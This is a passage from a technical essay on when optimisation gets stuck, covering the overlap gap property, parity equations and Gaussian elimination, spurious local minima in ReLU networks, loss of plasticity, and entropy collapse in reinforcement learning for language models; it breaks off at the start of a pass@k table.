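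In a large club this group almost always has about 2 log₂ n members. A simple method picks people one at a time, each of whom knows everybody chosen so far. Every choice rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so the group stops growing at about log₂ n members, half the possible size. If each move can only add one person, the group is then at a local optimum. In 1976 the computer scientist Richard Karp challenged his colleagues to find a polynomial-time method that does better. Nobody had succeeded by 2025, according to *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (Gamarnik, 2025).

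A problem has the overlap gap property if any two near-optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, with no pair at the distances in between. In the club, a count of pairs reveals the gap. Write L for log₂ n, and consider groups with αL members. The expected number of pairs of such groups that have xL members in common is roughly 2 to the power

L²(2α − α² − x + x²/2).

For α = 1.72, or 86 per cent of the maximum size, the expression in brackets is negative when x lies between about 0.81 and 1.19. A sufficiently large club therefore almost certainly contains no two groups of this size that share between about 47 and 69 per cent of their members.

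This is an obstacle for stable algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the problem changes slightly. Suppose we go through every pair of members in the club, one at a time, deciding afresh whether they know each other, and run the algorithm after each change. Under a stronger form of the property, the gap also separates near-optimal groups from different clubs in this sequence. Since the last club is independent of the first, their near-optimal groups must be far apart.

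Suppose no near-optimal answer differs from the algorithm's first answer by between 30 and 50 per cent, and no single change to the club alters the algorithm's answer by more than 1 per cent. The difference from the first answer starts at 0 and has to end above 50 per cent, so some answers along the way must differ by between 30 and 50 per cent. Those answers cannot be near-optimal, so the algorithm has failed on at least one of the clubs.

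Gamarnik, Jagannath and Wein (2020), in *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems*, used this argument against several kinds of algorithm. One kind computes each part of its answer as a low-degree polynomial in the data, which can express many of the best known methods for these problems. Another consists of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, with a limited number of layers. They also proved that Langevin dynamics, a continuous version of gradient descent with noise, does not get near the optimum of one such problem in time proportional to the number of variables. They conjecture that it needs exponential time, but their method cannot prove this.

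Local algorithms, which set each part of a solution using only its immediate surroundings, are also stable, so the gap blocks them too. According to *Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026), more recent proofs extend to online algorithms, which must make final choices as the data arrive.

In several problems, known methods reach the proven limit. One example is finding the largest set of unlinked points in a sparse random network. The gap between pairs of solutions prevents local algorithms from exceeding about 85 per cent of the maximum. Comparing more than two solutions at a time lowers the limit to half the maximum for all stable algorithms, and simple methods reach that limit.

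Many local optima do not by themselves create such a gap. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, each of n variables is +1 or −1, each pair of variables has a random weight, and the aim is to maximise the sum, over all pairs, of the weight times the product of the two variables. The weights conflict with each other, and the landscape has many local optima. But physicists and mathematicians believe that the model has no gap, and if they are right, an algorithm by Andrea Montanari gets as close to the optimum as one likes in polynomial time.

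An optimiser can succeed even when most good solutions are isolated. In the symmetric binary perceptron, the task is to choose n signs so that many random sums all stay within fixed limits. Almost every solution is far from all the others, yet algorithms find solutions when there are few enough sums. A stable algorithm that succeeds must be reaching one of the rare solutions that have others nearby, because stable algorithms cannot reliably find the isolated ones (*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, 2026). Algorithms can also be made to favour regions where solutions are dense, and *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) reports that this lets them solve harder versions of many random puzzles.

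### An easy problem with a gap

By the early 2020s, many researchers treated the overlap gap property as evidence that a problem is hard for efficient algorithms in general. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, showed that this can be wrong. Their example is the shortest path between two points in a sparse random network. Any two near-shortest paths share either all of their links or very few. If they shared half, the other halves would form a short loop near one end, and such loops are rare in these networks.

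Yet breadth-first search, which students learn in their first course on algorithms, finds the shortest path quickly. It marks all the neighbours of the starting point, then all of their unmarked neighbours, and so on until it reaches the destination, looking at each link at most twice. Removing one link can switch its answer to a completely different path, so the algorithm is not stable and the gap does not stop it.

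Li and Schramm also found a polynomial, of degree slightly lower than log n, that identifies the links on near-shortest paths with a probability close to 1. The theorems against low-degree polynomials allow this, because the argument about the sequence of clubs shows only that an algorithm fails somewhere in the sequence. It therefore excludes algorithms that almost never fail, but not those that fail occasionally. Within two months, other researchers had shown that for some problems, including that of the club, certain low-degree polynomials cannot succeed even a fixed fraction of the time.

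*Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (Koehler and Shin, 2025) found that the gap depends on how one describes the problem. Suppose two paths lead from S to T, one through a, b and c and the other through d and e. An optimiser that has the longer path and can replace only one intermediate point at a time is stuck, because every replacement breaks the path.

Now let each solution be a tree that connects every point to S. The optimiser tries to lower the sum of the points' distances from S along the tree. If T is attached to c, the distances are 1, 2 and 3 for a, b and c, 4 for T, and 1 and 2 for d and e, which add up to 13. Moving T from c to e shortens its distance to 3 and lowers the sum to 12, and the tree now contains the shortest path from S to T.

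A search over trees that moves one point at a time in this way cannot get stuck, because every local optimum is global. When no move helps, no point is more than one link further from S along the tree than any of its neighbours. The distance along the tree therefore rises by at most 1 with each link of a true shortest path from S, so it never exceeds the true distance.

Koehler and Shin prove that the gap disappears when the solutions are trees. They also simulated networks of 100,000 points and gradually redrew the links. As they did so, the share of links common to the old and new shortest-path trees fell smoothly, but the share common to the old and new shortest paths to a single destination dropped abruptly to zero.

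### Solving parity equations

Parity equations show even more clearly how much a new description can help. Each variable is 0 or 1, and each equation states whether the sum of certain variables is odd or even. Computer scientists call the task of satisfying all the equations XORSAT, after the logical operation "exclusive or". Here is a small case with four variables:

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is odd
- x₁ + x₂ + x₄ is even
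- x₁ + x₃ + x₄ is even
- x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is even

Suppose a local search tries to reduce the number of violated equations and starts with all four variables at 0, where only the first equation is violated. Changing x₁ repairs it but breaks the second and third. Changing x₂ or x₃ also repairs it but breaks two others. Changing x₄ leaves the first equation violated and breaks the remaining three. No single change reduces the number of violated equations, so the search is at a local optimum. Changing two variables at once does not help either, because it always leaves at least one equation violated.

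Algebra solves the system in a few lines. Each variable appears in three of the equations, so adding all four shows that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is odd. By the first equation, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is odd, so x₄ must be 0. Comparing the total with each of the other equations in the same way gives x₃ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 1. This solution is three changes away from the starting point, and every route that changes one variable at a time passes through an assignment worse than the starting point.

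Larger systems are hard for local search for the same reason. *Relaxation and Metastability in the RandomWalkSAT search procedure* points out that changing a variable breaks every satisfied equation that contains it and repairs every unsatisfied one. Once most equations hold, most changes therefore break more than they repair. An assignment can also have a nearly perfect score and still be far from a solution, as the small example shows.

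Random systems of equations with three variables per equation are especially hard for local search when they have between 0.818 and 0.918 equations per variable. These systems almost always have solutions, but the solutions fall into exponentially many separate clusters. According to *Solving satisfiability problems by fluctuations*, there are also exponentially many states in which a search can linger, and these keep even the best local algorithms from finding a solution quickly.

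Yung (2024) proved part of this account in *Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem*. The algorithms he studied set variables one at a time, looking only at the equations near each one. With at least thirteen variables per equation, they almost always fail once the solutions have split into clusters, even if they analyse those nearby equations perfectly. His proof uses the overlap gap property of the system's core, the part left after removing the variables that are easy to set last.

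Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, avoids all of this. It takes an equation that contains x₁ and adds it to every other equation that contains x₁. Twice any variable is even, so x₁ vanishes from those other equations. The method then removes x₂ and later variables in the same way, until it can read off one variable and work backwards to the rest. With 1,000 equations in 1,000 variables, there are about 10^301 possible assignments. Elimination takes up to 1,000 rounds, each of which changes up to 1,000 equations with up to 1,000 terms, so it needs about 10^9 steps, or roughly a second on an ordinary computer.

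Elimination changes the equations while keeping their set of solutions the same. It never holds a complete assignment that it tries to improve, so it doesn't use the number of violated equations and never has to pass through a worse assignment to reach a better one.

More computing power would not have made up for the difference. If the time a local search needs doubles with every ten extra variables, a computer a thousand times faster could handle about a hundred more variables in the same time. Elimination takes time that grows with the cube of the number of variables, so the same computer could handle ten times as many.

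### Whether a better description exists

Parity equations have a helpful description, but for many hard problems nobody knows of one. No description can make every case of an NP-hard problem quick to translate and solve unless P = NP, because translating the case and then searching would be a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem.

A small change in the question can also make a good description useless. Suppose some of the parity equations contradict each other, and the task is to satisfy as many as possible. Elimination can detect the contradiction but not identify which equations to give up. *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007) notes that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee satisfying more than half of the maximum number of equations that can hold at once. Random guessing satisfies half of all the equations on average.

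Errors in the equations cause similar trouble, because elimination adds equations together. If each equation has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the sum of 200 of them is right only about 51 per cent of the time.

For random problems such as the club problem, nobody has a proof either way. Gamarnik thinks the limits on stable algorithms may well apply to every polynomial-time algorithm, but considers a proof out of reach for now. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ, because it would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the large groups that almost always exist, even though anyone can check a proposed group quickly.

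The remaining evidence is indirect. Half a century without progress on Karp's challenge is some evidence that the problem is hard, and an algorithm that succeeded despite the overlap gap would probably have to be of a new kind. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) argues that an unstable algorithm would need to use the structure of the problem in a fundamentally new way. But Gaussian elimination already does this for parity equations, which also have the gap. Li and Schramm recall that, before the shortest-path result, most researchers regarded parity as a special case because of its algebra.

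Li and Schramm list some differences between finding shortest paths and the problems that still look hard. For example, a random network has relatively few near-shortest paths, while the hard-looking problems tend to have a vast number of near-optimal solutions. The gap is also less certain to appear in a given network than in a given instance of those problems. They do not know which of these differences, if any, explains why finding shortest paths is easy.

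An optimiser cannot tell from the way its search stalls whether a fast method exists, because the search can stall in much the same way in either case. Replacing "exclusive or" with an ordinary "or" turns the parity puzzle into K-SAT, where each condition requires at least one of K statements to be true. For large K, the best known algorithms stop finding solutions at far fewer conditions than the variables could satisfy, and nobody knows a counterpart to elimination, the fast method for the parity puzzle. Yet *Solving satisfiability problems by fluctuations* finds that local algorithms behave very similarly on both puzzles, and *Approximate analysis of search algorithms with "physical" methods* reports that some algorithms that need exponential time on random K-SAT also do badly on parity equations.

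## Experiments on training neural networks

Results on worst cases and random puzzles do not show how hard it is to train a neural network. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the slope of a network's loss. They named local minima as the most obvious drawback of training this way, but reported that their networks rarely got stuck in a bad one unless the networks had barely enough connections for the task. They suggested that adding a few connections would open paths around the barriers. In 1988 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert doubted that such results on small problems would carry over to large ones.

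Early theoretical results were mixed. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum is global in a two-layer linear network, whose units only add up weighted inputs. But in 1996 Peter Auer and colleagues showed that even a single nonlinear unit can have exponentially many local minima.

In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points are a bigger obstacle than local minima when a network has many weights. If each direction at a point of zero slope were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance that all of them curve up, as at an ordinary local minimum, would be about one in a thousand with ten directions and one in 10^301 with a thousand directions. The directions in a real landscape are not independent, but some models of random landscapes from physics behave similarly. In these models, nearly every point of zero slope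 at a high loss is a saddle, and the local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. Dauphin and colleagues looked for points of zero slope in small networks and found that those with higher error had more directions that curve down.

A neural network's landscape is not random, however, so this argument could not rule out bad local minima.

### Proof that bad minima exist

In one simple test, a fixed network, the teacher, produces the correct answers, and a second network, the student, learns to match them. Each unit is a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network's output is the sum of its units' outputs, and the loss is half the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs.

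A student network with as many units as the teacher can copy it exactly, so the lowest possible loss is 0. If a student stops at a higher loss, a better solution must exist.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that such students can get stuck. They ran gradient descent from random weights until the slope had almost vanished. To show that a true local minimum lay nearby, they computed an upper limit s on the slope, the smallest curvature c in any direction, and a limit B on how fast the curvature could change. At a distance t from the point, the loss must have risen by at least

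ct²/2 − st − Bt³/6.

When s is small enough, this is positive for some small t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. For a student with six units, the sphere's radius was about one ten-millionth and the loss was about 0.025, too large to fall to 0 over so short a distance.

Safran and Shamir confirmed bad local minima for every size from 6 to 20 units when the student and teacher were equally large, and for several students with one unit more than the teacher. Checking for a local minimum is NP-hard in general, but it was feasible in these cases because the loss curved clearly upwards in every direction. Their proof covers teachers whose units have perpendicular weight vectors of equal length. It extends to nearly all randomly chosen teachers when the networks have enough inputs,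 because those teachers come close to meeting this condition.

Bad local minima also occur with real data. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, proved that they exist for networks with one layer of ReLU units and a single output, on any set of distinct examples that a linear formula cannot fit perfectly. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 and the correct answers are 1, 0 and 1. The network has a bad local minimum where it outputs the best straight line, a constant ⅔, with a total squared error of ⅔. Two ReLU units can fit the examples exactly, one responding to positive inputs and the other to negative ones.

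Now suppose both units start with a large constant added to their inputs, so they are active on all three examples. They then behave like linear units, and small changes to their weights will not switch them off on any example. If the network's output is the straight line that best fits the examples, no small change can improve it, so the network is at a local minimum.

The construction works for any number of units in the network. Extra width therefore cannot remove every bad minimum, although it might make training much less likely to end at one. Yun and colleagues studied only the loss landscape, so their theorem does not establish how often training ends at a bad minimum.

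### How often training gets stuck

The most detailed measurements come from Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp Description of Local Minima in the Loss Landscape*. They used a teacher network with 17 units and started student networks of each of three sizes from 10,000 random settings. Their equations track only the overlaps between the units' weight vectors, which determine the loss when the inputs are normally distributed. The equations describe gradient descent on unlimited data, and training on one new example at a time if the steps are small enough and the networks have many inputs.

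The students that got stuck did not stop at arbitrary losses. Their losses clustered at a few separate levels, depending on how many of their units pointed the wrong way, meaning roughly opposite to the teacher's units that they should have matched:

| Units pointing the wrong way | Student with 17 units | Student with 18 units | Student with 19 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
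| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

The remaining runs, nearly a fifth of those with 18 units, ended elsewhere, for instance with five or six units pointing the wrong way.

When student and teacher are the same size, runs get stuck more often as both grow. Huang and colleagues separately found that the share of runs reaching the global minimum fell from 98.8 per cent with 6 units to 66.4 per cent with 10 and 5.2 per cent with 20. By the restart formula, 99 per cent confidence requires 33 starts at a success rate of 13.09 per cent and about 87 at 5.2 per cent. Adding two units to a 17-unit student takes much less computation than restarting, because it increases the number of weights by about 12 per cent and a single run then nearly always succeeds.

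The stuck students still came close to success. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, the average loss at the bad minima with 17 units was 0.027. A student that gives the same answer to every input has a loss of at least 2.9, so the stuck students' loss was about 99 per cent lower.

### Why a unit stays pointed the wrong way

A ReLU outputs z/2 + |z|/2, where z is the weighted sum of its inputs. Negating every weight negates z, which changes the sign of the first term but leaves the second unchanged. A student unit whose weights are the negatives of the teacher unit's therefore matches the teacher's second term but gets the sign of the first wrong.

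The other units can correct most of the error. The first halves are linear, so they add up across units, and each of the other units can shift slightly toward the neglected direction to bring the total close to its correct value.

In the smallest example that Safran and Shamir found, each of the teacher's six units responds to a different input with a weight of 1. Five of the student's units nearly match the teacher's, with a weight of about 0.99 on the correct input. The sixth should have a weight of 1 on the first input but has −0.60. Each of the other five has a weight of 0.31 on that input, where the teacher's corresponding units have 0. The student's six weights on the first input add up to 0.94, close to the teacher's total of 1.

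To turn round, the sixth unit would have to raise its weight on the first input through zero. On the way, it would lose much of the half that is already correct. The linear total would also become too large, because the other units already supply nearly all of it. The loss rises at first whichever way the unit moves, so gradient descent leaves it where it is. Huang and colleagues find that this arrangement becomes unstable when too many units point the wrong way, because the others then have too much to correct.

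This explanation fits the results for other kinds of unit. Leaky ReLUs, which let through a small fraction of any negative sum, also ended up pointing the wrong way. Some other units have an S-shaped response that only changes sign when z does, so reversing one would make its entire output wrong. In a handful of runs with these units, none ended up pointing the wrong way.

### What extra units change

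Huang and colleagues also took stuck students and slightly disturbed their weights. A 17-unit student returned to the same point. But when they added an eighteenth unit with all its weights at zero before the disturbance, the new unit's weights grew and the loss fell. Adding the unit had turned the local minimum into a saddle point. Safran and colleagues had proved in 2021 that splitting one unit into two can have this effect. The effect explains why no 18-unit student ended with exactly one unit pointing the wrong way.

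States with two or more such units survive because they use the extra unit as well. Safran and Shamir found an example in one of 1,000 runs with an eight-unit teacher and a nine-unit student. Seven of the student's units nearly matched the teacher's, and the other two both pointed away from the teacher's eighth unit.

Extra width also changes how solutions connect. Swapping two units in a student gives a different set of weights with the same output. With 17 units, the easiest path Huang and colleagues found between two such solutions crossed regions of higher loss, but with 18 units it stayed level. Of the four paths they examined for 18-unit students with two units pointing the wrong way, one stayed level, two fell to zero loss partway, and one still crossed a barrier. Some of these students may therefore be next to a level route to the global minimum, but gradient descent would have no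 slope to follow along it.

Surplus units help only if training can switch them off. When Huang and colleagues forced every unit to keep a fixed length, the two surplus units in a 19-unit student kept adding to the output, and the loss never fell below about 0.355. When they kept all the units perpendicular to one another, students with two units could still learn, but those with 17 could not, apparently because units need to overlap for a while before each specialises in part of the task. Both constraints prevent some of the updates that ordinary gradient descent can make.

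The exact success rates are uncertain, because a second table in the same paper, which compares training methods, gives different ones. With 19 units, plain gradient descent succeeds in 77.50 per cent of runs in the second table and 99.63 per cent in the first. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. It is too large to be due to chance, which would rarely shift a rate based on 10,000 runs by more than a percentage point. Counting unfinished runs as failures could lower the second table's rates, but it wouldn't explain why its rate with 18 units is higher than the first table's, at 64.18 per cent compared with 59.29.

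The higher figure for 19 units has better support. In the second table, a method that also trains the weights that add up the units' outputs succeeded in 99.48 per cent of runs. Safran and Shamir found no bad minimum in 1,000 runs with the same numbers of units. The two studies disagree more about networks with one extra unit. Safran and Shamir found that 20.9 per cent of runs ended at bad minima, while Huang and colleagues, in a separate count, found 36.9 per cent. The benefit of a second extra unit is therefore clearer than the exact benefit of the first.

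### Training that fails without a local minimum

Training could still fail even if a landscape had no bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for tree tensor networks. The nodes in these networks are arranged in a tree, and each node multiplies the outputs of the nodes below it together with its own weights and sums the results.

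Such a network can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s among n binary inputs is odd or even. Each node takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If n is a power of two, the network has n − 1 nodes with eight weights each. A network for 64 inputs has only 504 weights and computes its answer quickly.

Learning parity is much harder. Suppose the correct answer is whether an unknown subset of n input bits contains an odd number of ones. There are 2^n possible subsets, and any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all possible inputs. An average over many examples therefore reveals almost nothing about which subset is correct. Michael Kearns proved that no method relying only on such averages, at limited precision, can learn every parity function in polynomial time. This includes gradient descent on the full data, because the slope is an average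 over examples. Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as a parity equation, can find the subset from little more than n error-free examples.

Furman and colleagues prove that, for any function a given tree tensor network can represent, every minimum-norm local minimum is global. A set of weights is minimum-norm if no other set that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squares. For example, doubling all the weights in one node and halving those in the node above it leaves the function unchanged but can increase the sum of squares. If gradient descent with very small steps starts at a minimum-norm point, every later point it reaches is also minimum-norm. A penalty on large weights drives it towards such points.

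They also prove a weaker result for weights that are not minimum-norm. From any point that is not a global minimum, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. The loss may stay flat for a long stretch of that path, so gradient descent may have no slope to follow.

Flat saddle points are another possible explanation for the difficulty. Furman and colleagues examine a network whose weights are all ½, which gives "odd" and "even" equal support whatever the inputs. For the output to begin following the parity of all n inputs, every node has to pass on some information about it. A small change to one node achieves nothing unless all the others change too. The improvement depends on the product of these small changes, so it is tiny at first.

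By their theorem, the loss near this point can fall by at most a constant times the distance from the point raised to the power n/2 + 1, where n is the number of inputs. With 64 inputs, the power is 33. Gradient descent on the earlier example, x² − y⁴, took about 2.5 million steps to escape from y = 0.001. If y⁴ were replaced by y³³, gradient descent with the same step size would need about 10^29 steps, even starting from y = 0.1.

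The loss curve would look much like that of a network at a local minimum, but restarting would not solve the problem, because Kearns's theorem applies to any method based on such averages, including one that restarts a polynomial number of times.

Furman and colleagues suggest that these saddles may make parity hard to learn, but nobody has proved it. Their calculation concerns one particular point, which training from random weights might never approach. Their theorem about local minima assumes that the network can represent the target exactly, that the loss is squared error, and that the connections form a tree. They show that bad local minima can appear when these assumptions are relaxed, so the theorem does not conflict with the bad minima in ReLU networks.

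### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn after long training on changing data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues published a large study of it in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, they trained a network on thousands of tasks in sequence, each with two kinds of photograph to tell apart. According to an earlier version of the study, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves. The later tasks were no harder, so the long training had made the network worse at learning.

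Several changes inside a network can cause this. Some ReLU units end up with a negative sum for every input, so they always output 0 and the gradient for their weights is 0. Other units become duplicates of one another, and the weights can grow so large that each training step changes the network relatively little.

In loss of plasticity, training on old tasks leaves the network at a bad starting point for new ones, so it learns them too slowly or ends at a poor result. This is different from being at a local minimum, which belongs to a particular loss. When the task changes, the loss changes too, and the old weights will usually lie on a slope of the new loss, so training can still move them.

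Comparing a stuck network with freshly initialised ones can distinguish a poor local minimum from a loss of plasticity. In the experiment with a 17-unit teacher and student, most fresh students also got stuck. When a network has lost plasticity, fresh networks of the same design learn the new task well. The two problems can overlap, since units that always output 0 create a plateau, and a network with few working units may then settle at a poor local minimum for the new task.

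Dohare and colleagues kept networks able to learn by continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random weights. This partial restart keeps most of what the network has learned. Clare Lyle and colleagues found in 2024 that loss of plasticity has several independent causes, and that treating only one is often not enough. They got good results by combining two common techniques, one that rescales the signals inside each layer and one that keeps the weights small.

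Reinforcement learning can also get stuck at a local optimum, because a policy changes its own training data as it improves. A policy that stops exploring has a different problem.

Language models may have a related difficulty when developers adapt them after their main training. Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the open language model OLMo-1B did over 2 per cent worse after instruction tuning when it had first been trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than 2.3 trillion. They traced this to the model's weights becoming more sensitive, so that later changes did more damage to what the model had already learned. A lower loss in the first stage of training can therefore leave a worse starting point for the second. This isn't loss of plasticity in the usual sense, because the model can still learn.

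### Where the training of large language models ends

Checking directly whether a large language model has reached a local minimum is difficult. The 17-unit student networks that Safran and Shamir checked had 289 weights, so a table of curvatures for every pair of weights had about 84,000 entries. For a model with 70 billion weights, the table would have about 5 × 10^21. Researchers can estimate the largest curvatures without writing out the table, but ruling out every downward direction is much harder.

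There is good evidence, though, that such models do not stop at a global minimum. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of language models in 2022 and fitted a formula for the final loss:

1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. For their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.94. Doubling the data lowers this to 1.91, and unlimited data would lower it to about 1.77. Other researchers have disputed the exact constants, but not that more data helps. If a network of the same size can reach a lower loss after longer training, the shorter run did not end at the global minimum.

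Developers have since trained models for much longer relative to their size. Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights were still improving after training on up to 15 trillion tokens. Runs like these end when the developer uses up the planned computation or data, not when the loss stops falling.

The loss curve can still look flat at the end of a run because developers usually shrink the step size towards zero. In 2024, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared the loss landscape to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. With large steps, the weights bounce between the sides as they move downstream. When the steps shrink, the weights settle towards the floor and the loss drops quickly, but progress downstream slows. If the developer keeps the steps large for longer before shrinking them, the weights end up further downstream, at a lower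 loss. In this picture, the model ends near a minimum in the steep directions but not at a minimum overall.

None of this rules out a language model ending at a bad local minimum, because a model might keep improving for a long time and still be heading for one. But as long as more training on similar data lowers the loss, a finished model is limited at least partly by how long its developers trained it.

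The experiments on small networks support the idea that extra width makes bad minima easier to avoid, as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams suspected. Several groups have also proved that, in the limit of infinitely many units, training reaches the global minimum under certain conditions. Huang and colleagues point out that such proofs give little guidance on how wide a real network must be. Two surplus units were enough for a teacher network with 17 units, but nobody knows how many units a perfect model of human text would need, or whether today's models have more than that.

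These success rates do not transfer to large language models, which have many layers and train on text with methods more elaborate than plain gradient descent. Their reported loss is an average over a vast number of different predictions, so it can keep falling while the model makes no progress on a particular skill. If a skill required many parts of the network to change together, as parity does in a tree tensor network, training could stall on it for a very long time with hardly any sign in the overall loss.

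## Experiments on reinforcement learning

Safran and Shamir supplied the examples their student networks trained on, but in reinforcement learning a policy produces its own training data by trying actions. If it stops trying the actions that would lead to something better, it can get stuck even when it isn't near a local minimum in weight space.

### What a policy never tries

Suppose a policy can tackle a certain kind of problem by method A, which works 60 per cent of the time, or by method B, which always works, but it chooses B only once in a thousand attempts. The chance that B appears at all in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6 per cent. The rest of the time, training can only compare attempts that used A, and these contain no evidence that B is better. For the same reason, later training may fail to remove an unwanted behaviour that never appears during that training.

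In practice, this policy is on a plateau. It is not strictly at a local optimum, because choosing B slightly more often would raise its average reward slightly. But that slope is tiny, since in the usual kind of policy it shrinks in proportion to the probability of choosing B. The learning algorithm also has to estimate the slope from the policy's own samples, which rarely include B.

Language models face this problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains them on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same problem several times, and each answer receives an advantage,

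Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(s + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of those rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one answer out of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.26.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a group adds nothing to the update when every answer in it is wrong. All the rewards are 0 and so is their average, so every advantage is 0. A group of entirely correct answers has no effect either.

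Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts. A group of 16 answers includes a correct one 1.6 per cent of the time; otherwise, the update from that problem is zero. If training returns to the problem twenty times, the model has about a 27 per cent chance of finding a correct answer. For a problem that it solves once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.03 per cent.

The model may still improve on such a problem, because training on other problems changes the same weights. Some methods also learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. If each wrong answer receives a reward of −1 and the method does not subtract the group's average, training shifts probability from those answers to others, but without identifying which of the others is right.

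### When rewards mislead

In some tasks, the rewards lead away from the best solution. In the Atari game Pitfall!, the player usually loses points to hazards well before reaching any treasure. A program that stands still therefore scores better than one that explores a little, which makes standing still a local optimum.

In 2019 Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at Uber AI Labs introduced Go-Explore for games of this kind. It keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It saves situations because they are new, so the score does not have to rise along the way. Once it has found a high-scoring route, a second stage trains a policy to follow that route reliably. With some built-in knowledge of the game, Go-Explore was the first learning program to score above zero on Pitfall! without human demonstrations.

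The first version returned to earlier situations by reloading a saved state of the game, which a robot in the real world cannot do. A later version trained a policy to find its way back. Both need a rule for deciding which situations count as different, because an archive that treated every tiny variation as new would soon become unmanageable.

### Entropy collapse

A policy may explore widely at first and then stop. Its entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the available actions. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. If it chooses one of them 99 per cent of the time, its entropy is about 0.08 bits, and it has an 85 per cent chance of choosing that action 16 times in a row.

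Entropy collapse occurs when a policy loses randomness during training and then tries few new answers. It reinforces itself because the policy produces its most probable answers most often, so they receive most of the rewards, and training makes them even more probable.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on some 17,000 mathematics problems. With plain GRPO, the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their randomness, fell rapidly. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose sharply and then levelled off. Another run added a bonus for randomness whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Accuracy kept improving and ended higher, so the model could do better than the first run's plateau with the same data.

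They traced the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which training makes more likely. One cause is GRPO's limit on how far each update can raise a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, GRPO rewards raising a token's probability from 1 per cent only as far as 1.2 per cent, even if the token was part of a rare correct answer. Raising the limit to 28 per cent prevented the collapse. Less varied training problems tended to make the collapse worse.

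In some runs, the collapse leads to outright failure. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 104 billion weights and tried removing the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference version. Small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that updated the weights then grew without limit. Entropy collapsed, and eventually the reward crashed.

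Low entropy is not always a problem, because a policy that has found the best answer gains nothing by varying it. Jin and colleagues found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy across their tests, and on coding problems accuracy was higher when entropy was lower. High entropy also does not guarantee varied answers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that some models became less predictable from token to token during RLVR while their final answers became more alike.

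### Counting what a model can solve

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve problems that were previously beyond it if the policy learns only from its own successes. They usually compare the trained model with its base model (the same model before RLVR) on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

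Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10 per cent of the time. If training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on the first and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 per cent, but average pass@64 falls from 99.9 to 50 per cent.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the model solved these percentages within k attempts:

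| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
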